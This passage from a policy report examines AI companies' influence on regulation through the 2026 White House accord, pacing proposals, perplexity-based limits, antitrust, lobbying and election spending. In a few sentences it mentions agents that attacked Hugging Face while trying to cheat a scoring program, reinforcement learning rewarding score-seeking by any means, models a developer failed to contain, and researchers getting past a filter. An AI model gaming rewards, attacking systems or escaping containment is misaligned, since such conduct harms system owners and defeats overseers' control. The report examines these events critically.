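Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. Amodei reported that evaluators had begun work by the end of November. He also welcomed White House moves towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a modest start on the third step.

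Embedded evaluators would solve one problem with the OpenAI investigation, because they would already be inside the company when something went wrong and the company could not confine them to a particular week. How useful they are to a regulator depends on their terms. An evaluator who can read everything but needs the company's permission to publish can warn only the company's management. If the company can end the arrangement at any time, it can also remove an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

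### What six companies signed

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the voluntary commitments of 2023, did not sign. The accord has four layers and originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed on dates with a White House task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

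| Layer | What the companies promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways | Announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026; set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checks | Have a team check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December |
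| Outside checks | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Hire an auditor by 31 December |
| Board oversight | Have a committee of independent directors receive reports from all these teams and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments by promising outside auditors and a role for the board. It also addresses the kind of failure that had just occurred at OpenAI.

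However, the accord has no penalties, and nobody is responsible for enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Each company sets the standards that its auditor will apply. The accord also sets no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Unlike the Illinois law, it does not require a company to publish any of the auditor's findings.

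Compliance will be a very small burden for these companies. Anthropic had already promised to admit embedded evaluators, so the outside auditor adds hardly anything to its obligations. The accord did not change the law, although it acknowledges that writing the measures into law or regulations may eventually make sense. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Sacks's view prevails, the accord could become a reason not to legislate, the effect Yew and Judge feared from voluntary safety measures.

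Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton may also let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

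Clayton, who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, knows this model from finance. American stockbrokers belong to a self-regulatory body that writes rules and fines members, but the commission must approve most of its rules and can overturn its decisions. An AI version without a public agency overseeing it would let the companies decide what counted as safe. Stigler would have expected them to also make it hard for newcomers to join.

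### The delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei proposed that federal legislation rest on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Risk assessments and audits already appear in state laws or the FRONTIER Act, and the Act's licensed evaluators resemble embedded ones. The two proposals to limit speed are new. None of the American laws or bills of 2023 to 2026 that the companies fought over would have limited how quickly a developer could improve its models.

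He also wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, which states could exceed in most areas, and that following it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Both points are hard to reconcile with the leaked draft bill, which would have stopped states from suspending a dangerous model.

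Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Instead, Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

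In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep working on smaller models during the delay and its competitors have not stopped. Anthropic had argued earlier that if one developer paused alone, this "would change who the front-runner is", according to a report quoted by Downes (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

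The delay may do more good by allowing security and alignment work than by giving the world more time. Outsiders can judge this only if Anthropic or its evaluators describe what the company changed before it started training.

### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a developer show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring ability by perplexity.

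Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Real models predict tokens, but the calculation is the same.) If the words that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a model gave the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

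Developers could agree, for example, not to train a model to a perplexity below 2, measured on a secret collection of texts, without first showing that its safeguards were adequate. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that developers can track during training, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation usually requires a model that can already do the dangerous thing.

Choosing the limit would be difficult. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next token better than people did, so a limit set at the human score would be useless. Someone would have to work out what perplexity corresponds to each dangerous ability, and there may be no stable answer.

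On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In 2020 he had led research on how predictably the logarithm of perplexity falls as developers use more computing power. He offered to collaborate but had three objections to Pachocki's yardstick.

Kaplan argued that perplexity does not measure much of what makes a model capable. After a model has learned to predict text, developers improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. This can turn a model from a mediocre programmer into an excellent one without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore keep its models' perplexity above the limit for years and still build something dangerous.

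He also thought the measure was easy to game. A developer could make its model shift half of each word's probability onto thousands of words that never occur. The correct word's probability would halve, so a perplexity of 2 would become 4. The model's most likely word would usually stay the same, and its answers would hardly change. An embedded evaluator could probably detect this, but a regulator who received only the perplexity figure could not.

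Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, because that would be the easiest remaining way to improve their models. This is worrying because reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue a high score by any available means, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat a scoring program.

Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, but regulators do not need to take his word, because any developer can check how closely perplexity follows ability in its own models, and outsiders can do the same with open models. His objections rule out using perplexity as the only limit, but it might still be useful as an early warning, alongside tests of what a model can do once its training is complete.

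### Safety cooperation and antitrust law

When competitors agree to slow down, they may be protecting the public or forming a cartel. American antitrust law generally forbids them to agree to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe work. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduced pollution, through an agreement they had presented as cooperation against smog. The carmakers settled without a trial.

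Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. The most direct support would be an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety. The carmakers' case is a good reason to keep it narrow. Companies could agree on tests and on conditions for training more powerful models, provided a public agency approved and published each agreement. They would still have to compete as usual on prices, salaries and the sale of existing models. The agency should also be able to cancel any agreement that kept new companies out.

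Even a narrow agreement would help some companies more than others. Suppose the leading developer's models score 100 on some measure of ability and its rival's score 80. If both are allowed to improve by only 10 points a year, the leader keeps its 20-point advantage for as long as the rule lasts. If nobody is allowed to pass 110 without proving that its safeguards work, the leader has to stop first and the rival can catch up.

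Amodei's speed limit is closer to the first kind of rule and OpenAI's proposal to the second. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race and "beating OpenAI at its own game". Each company therefore favoured the kind of rule that suited its position. This doesn't show that either was insincere, but a legislator should not let one company choose the rule for both.

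Sacks, on the right, had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, and Karpf, on the other side, objected that companies were asking to police themselves. The proposals give the cartel theory some support, since they would restrain competition among the few companies able to build frontier models. But nobody had adopted them by early December, and the accord, the only agreement the companies had signed, does not limit the speed of development. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires a change in policy, and there has been none so far.

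### Who should set the pace

Karpf's main complaint was that a company's moral concerns, however genuine, cannot be relied on to match its interests. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he pointed out that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. He also criticised the comparison between METR and the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR has no such power behind it.

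He is right about the difference, but Amodei had asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. The objection applies better to the accord, which leaves everything to the companies. Even penalties are not enough unless the regulator is able and willing to act on what evaluators find. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, a Federal Reserve review found that the bank's supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough to make the bank fix them.

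Some critics wanted much stronger action. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic, by racing to build superintelligence, encourages its competitors to do the same, and that even the best safety practices it hopes they will copy are "woefully inadequate". He pointed to Amodei's admission that a company can still influence others from second place. This matters to the general argument for a cautious developer, because if second place gives nearly as much influence, Anthropic could give up its lead and add less to the danger. Amodei maintains that the leading company has more influence, but neither he nor Mowshowitz has measured the difference.

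On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers said more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

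The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, an Anthropic competitor. Most signers had no such connection, though, and anyone can confirm the central charge from Anthropic's own publications. Amodei still answers, in essence, that other companies would build the technology anyway and that Anthropic makes the outcome safer. The statement does not refute this, because a company can be unsafe and still be safer than its rivals. But it does undermine any attempt to rely on Anthropic's reputation instead of outside checks.

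Some critics object that slowing down would waste the benefits of AI. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) replies with the motto "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A serious accident could set the technology back for years, as nuclear accidents did to nuclear power in several countries. If developers believe this, they have a commercial reason to want pacing. They are then more likely to keep to an agreement, but regulators can learn less from the fact that they ask for one.

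### Which steps cost something

Signing the accord was not a costly signal, and neither was publishing an essay, though Amodei's warnings did damage Anthropic's relations with the administration.

Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may not have been much of a sacrifice, because OpenAI could apparently raise a great deal of money without a public sale. Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI might also have preferred to put off answering investors' questions about its recent security failures.

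Anthropic's actions in November probably cost it more, because delaying a training run delays the resulting product, and holding back new models means giving up sales while competitors continue. But both steps also helped Anthropic. The Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models in June after researchers got around a filter, so waiting for better filters reduced the chance of another recall. The announcement also came less than two weeks after the statement calling the company unsafe, when it badly needed to show restraint. An insincere company in the same position might also have accepted a six-week delay.

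Embedded evaluators could become the most convincing signal, because a company with something to hide would not want outsiders reading its internal records. The signal is convincing only if the evaluators can publish unwelcome findings and the company cannot remove them for it. Anthropic could show that both conditions hold by publishing the terms of the evaluators' access. A longer delay would also be more informative, particularly if evaluators found a problem in January and the company postponed its training run again.

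## What the cases share, and what studies of influence have measured

The eight cases are a small sample of disputes that made the news. Researchers have also used interviews, public comments and spending records to look for industry influence across a wider range of AI policies, but these studies trace influence less directly than the cases do.

### What policy experts saw in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

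Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and companies withholding or selecting information in 9. Flooding officials with information, the danger Wagner described, came up in only one.

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One thought developers had no such aim because they had yet to turn their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer applies, since Anthropic alone earns billions of dollars a year. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is still a good argument.

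Most of the experts did not think US policy was captured at the time. But they spoke before most of the eight disputes had begun, and people who attend policy dinners will notice advocacy more easily than a private threat. Wei's list may also have prompted some answers. One expert worried that voluntary practices such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were setting the agenda for regulation, and later rules support that concern. By July 2026, the EU's code and laws in three states all relied on developers writing such frameworks.

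### Evidence in public comments

Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They left out submissions shorter than two pages and used a language model to extract the sources that each commenter cited. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one from a university or civil society group cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

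Companies did not supply more technical material than other commenters, which counts against information capture through public comments. Trade associations complicate the result a little, because they cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest this is because companies leave the legal arguments to their associations.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of evidence, because a developer that describes its own unpublished tests may cite nothing and still tell officials something they could not learn elsewhere. Many of the 40 proceedings never led to a regulation, so the researchers could not test whether any comment made a difference.

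The result does not apply to private briefings, which leave no comment in a public file. Much of what mattered in the eight cases happened in private. Amodei offered senators confidential briefings in 2023, the EU's AI Office held workshops only for model providers, and Anthropic showed its draft bill to congressional offices before Politico published it. A company might submit a thin public comment because it has already made its case in a meeting.

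### Comparing comments with the final policy

A stronger test compares what commenters wanted with what the government adopted. Researchers have tried this with the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which drew about 10,000 comments. Most came from individuals and about 755 from organisations, according to IAPP.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used software to identify the main topics in the comments and in the plan. Individuals worried most about AI's effect on their lives. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns, such as security and AI development.

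The administration may have listened mainly to companies, but addressing the same topics as companies does not mean it took their positions. For example, requests for tighter and looser chip controls are both about security. The administration had also favoured rapid AI development before it asked for comments. Companies also disagreed among themselves. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) found broad support for light regulation in the private sector but called it "far from monolithic".

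The action plan does not bind federal agencies, so these comparisons provide little evidence about binding rules. Tran and colleagues cite computational studies of federal rules in general that found, at best, weak associations between commenters' requests and the final text.

### Spending on lobbying

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Frontier developers' own spending was modest compared with that of the largest technology companies.

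| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $13.1 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $13.1 million | About $6.5 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | Nearly $3 million | $2.2 million |

The 2025 figures for Meta and Google come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg. Those for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Meta's 2026 total combines quarterly figures from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The other 2026 totals come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report.

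Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, again the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million combined that quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Stan's company totals add up to only $4.4 million. POGO apparently counts more kinds of payment, so its figures are not directly comparable with Stan's.

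Lobbying disclosures list topics such as cybersecurity and copyright, but not whether a company spent the money to strengthen or weaken a bill. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI together spent less than a quarter as much as Meta, which had opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the European code. Meta also lobbies on many subjects besides AI, but the totals still do not suggest that the developers who warn most about AI dominate Washington by outspending everyone else.

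### Election money and the November results

AI companies and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 congressional elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Leading the Future, one of the two main rival networks of such groups, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

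Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic. The company gave $40 million in two donations to a group in the Public First network, according to the New York Post report *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic barred its money from being used for elections, while Amodei personally gave $1 million. The restriction may have had little effect if Anthropic's donations let the network spend more of its other money on campaigns.

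AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost, as did most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races.

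The money evidently did not guarantee victory, but the results are weak evidence of how much it helped. Republicans did badly overall. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and candidates in safe seats would probably have won without help.

The results are even weaker evidence of what voters thought of AI regulation. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

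Donors may also care more about gaining access to the winners, or frightening other legislators away from AI bills, than about who wins. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A better test will be how the new Congress votes on AI, and whether members who received money vote differently from similar members who did not.

### The eight cases under the four questions

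| Case | What did developers supply? | Who could check it? | Who pays? | What changed in the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings to Congress, 2023 | Warnings about biology; proposals for licences and compulsory tests | Almost nobody then; uplift trials came later | Leading developers, especially those with open models | No statute; a reporting order that lasted under 15 months |
| California's SB 1047 | Anthropic's amendments; other developers' objections | Anyone could compare the texts, but not check Anthropic's experience | Large developers, especially Meta | Nothing, because of the veto |
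| EU AI Act and code | Requests for lighter rules; safety frameworks as a model | Anyone could read the final texts; workshops were closed | Developers of the largest models | Binding duties, enforceable since August 2026 |
| State transparency laws | Existing frameworks; endorsements | Anyone can read the frameworks; California's incident reports are confidential | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Disclosure duties in three states; audits in Illinois |
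| Chip controls and copying | Smuggling anecdotes; accusations against Chinese developers | Trade figures are public; the evidence of who copied is not | Nvidia, foreign data centres and Chinese developers | Looser controls on sales, then tighter ones on rented chips |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Test results and early access | The UK institute and software makers | Anthropic and OpenAI, through delayed or lost sales | A voluntary testing order; export controls for under three weeks |
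| Federal drafts, 2026 | Anthropic's proposal and draft bill; OpenAI's framework | Anyone, once Politico published the draft | Mainly developers with billions in revenue | Nothing so far |
| Slowing development | Speed limits; access to OpenAI's records | Three outside researchers for six days | The companies, but the accord costs them little | Nothing; a voluntary accord |

Useful expertise, entry barriers and the weakening of stronger rules could each explain parts of this table. More than one can apply to the same company, which can give good advice on one clause and weaken the next.

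### Quick responses were cheap ones

Presidents and their officials responded to developers' evidence within months. President Trump signed the testing order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the White House condemned the copying of American models about two months after OpenAI and Anthropic complained. Legislatures were slower. California took a year after the veto to enact a milder law, and Congress still has not passed a safety law for frontier models.

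Better evidence did not always bring a faster response. Officials acted quickly on Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, much of which British testers confirmed, but also on the accusations of copying, which nobody outside the companies could fully check. The administration relaxed its chip controls even as the evidence of smuggling grew stronger. The cost to American companies is a more likely explanation for these responses than the strength of the evidence. A voluntary testing order and a memo against copying cost them very little, whereas tighter chip controls would have cost Nvidia sales.

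Anthropic's expertise best explains the response to Mythos Preview, because the company told officials about a danger they could not have discovered on their own before the announcement. The complaints about copying also served the companies' interest in keeping rivals out, although the White House defended legitimate distillation. Pressure to weaken the testing order explains why it stayed voluntary, but the known pressure came from presidential advisers rather than developers.

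Developers also partly controlled when officials received the evidence. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Amodei attended the White House gathering in late September without disclosing safety incidents that had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on 8 October, and one official complained that the company had been "hiding the ball". Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete. Waiting for reviews to finish is a fair reason for some delay, but only the company knew when they had started to show something serious.

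### Disclosure rules did better than safety standards

Three states now require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Newsom vetoed one proposed ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, and New York dropped another when it rewrote its law. The EU is the main exception, with large fines and binding duties to reduce risk. Even there, a developer that signs the code sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

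Limited expertise is a good explanation for the first disclosure laws. Nobody could confidently write a detailed safety standard in 2024, but a legislature can make companies publish their methods without knowing which ones work. Limited expertise doesn't explain why California dropped independent audits from SB 53, because an auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises before anyone agrees on what it should promise.

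Industry efforts to weaken the laws better explain the loss of the audits and the lower fines. These changes helped the whole industry, and trade associations were asking for lighter rules. But Newsom and Hochul also had their own reasons to avoid vague or heavy duties. Efforts to raise entry barriers explain very little, because all three laws exempt smaller companies from most of the requirements.

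*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on the eight voluntary commitments that the White House first obtained in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, a later signatory, scored lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. Some of the low scores may reflect secrecy, since a company has good reason not to describe its defences in public. But nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders could not distinguish secrecy from neglect, whereas a disclosure law at least gives somebody the power to ask companies for information.

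### Developers wanted more in principle than in bills

Developers tended to support strong rules less once someone had drafted them. Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, but OpenAI opposed California's milder bill a year later. Amodei asked Congress to require models to pass safety tests, but Anthropic then asked California to remove most penalties that applied before any harm. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed evaluators that the government would authorise and inspect, but its October draft let them certify themselves.

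There were exceptions. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 when no other leading developer did, and Anthropic and OpenAI both supported mandatory audits in Illinois. OpenAI later asked California to require monitoring during training, after it failed to contain its own models.

The wish for a lighter burden explains the direction of most requests better than expertise or a desire to shut out competitors. Expertise could produce this pattern innocently, because many flaws become visible only in a detailed text, as with SB 1047's rules on test plans. But if expertise were the whole explanation, companies would ask for stricter clauses about as often as looser ones, and they seldom asked for stricter ones. A company trying to shut out competitors would also want the more burdensome version of a rule to pass.

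Research on the wider industry suggests the same. Ball observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, though they have often used existing rules to their advantage. AI Accountability Lab found that "regulation stifles innovation" was among the most common justifications in the news reports it coded. Its researchers catalogued methods of influence, however, and did not try to measure how much capture there is.

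### Who carried the cost

Nearly all the safety rules in the table would fall mainly on large developers. Critics who feared the rules would hurt start-ups were therefore mostly wrong about the rules as written, at least as long as legislatures keep the thresholds up to date. The secret testing framework of 2026 comes closest to a barrier against small companies, but the administration chose to keep it secret.

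Costs were spread less evenly among the large developers. Meta, with its open models, usually had more to lose than Anthropic or OpenAI, and Anthropic seldom had to change much to comply with a rule it supported. A wish to burden rivals may partly explain this pattern, but companies may also simply support rules they already believe in and follow.

The argument that Anthropic's requests act as entry barriers is strongest for those on chips and copying. These requests put almost no burden on Anthropic and would hurt Chinese competitors, who had little influence in Washington. But Anthropic's security argument could also justify many of the same requests.

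When a rule failed or lost its penalties, some of the risk shifted to the public, which would bear most of the damage from a catastrophe. Lobbying disclosures do not include that risk, and the people who bear it were seldom present when the rules were discussed.

### Why influence is so hard to prove

Researchers often look for influence by comparing a company's requests with the final law. This is less informative than it seems when companies disagree, because a critic who looks for a winner afterwards will nearly always find one. If five developers are each equally likely to favour or oppose a clause, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets what it wanted is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, even if the legislature ignores them all.

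Similar wording is better evidence of influence, but it can have several causes. Microsoft and Google used identical words to request a change to the European code, and got it, but the drafters had a legal argument for the same change. SB 53 resembles Anthropic's published practices partly because legislators set out to make existing practices compulsory. New York's final text resembles Anthropic's preferences, but most of that text came from California's law.

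Of the eight cases, SB 1047 has the best-documented influence, because Anthropic's letter came before the amendments. Of the 16 requests compared earlier, the legislature adopted five in full and seven in part, and refused four. But start-ups had raised one of the same objections, and Senator Wiener might have corrected some of the other problems without Anthropic's help. The governor then vetoed the bill, so the amendments never became law.

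Nobody can observe what laws would have passed without the companies' involvement, so the closest substitute is to compare similar places. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 but took no official position on New York's bill while it was before the legislature, and the two states ended up with much the same law. This suggests, but only weakly, that Anthropic's endorsement was not decisive in California, because New York copied California's law and the two results are therefore not independent.

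Influence that comes before a bill's first draft is harder still to measure, because a study that starts with that draft would miss it, whether it was helpful or not. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that large companies don't need to capture AI regulations because they are the regulations' "father". That is too strong for the EU's AI Act, which OpenAI tried to weaken, and for the FRONTIER Act, which went further than Anthropic's draft. It is more persuasive about the safety framework, which became the basis of several laws. But METR, which is not a developer, introduced the idea, and companies and legislators may have adopted it because nobody had a better one.

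Researchers could settle some of the smaller questions with better records, such as minutes of the EU's workshops for model providers. Dated drafts and notes of who asked for what would at least let them check whether a company's request came before the change it supposedly caused.
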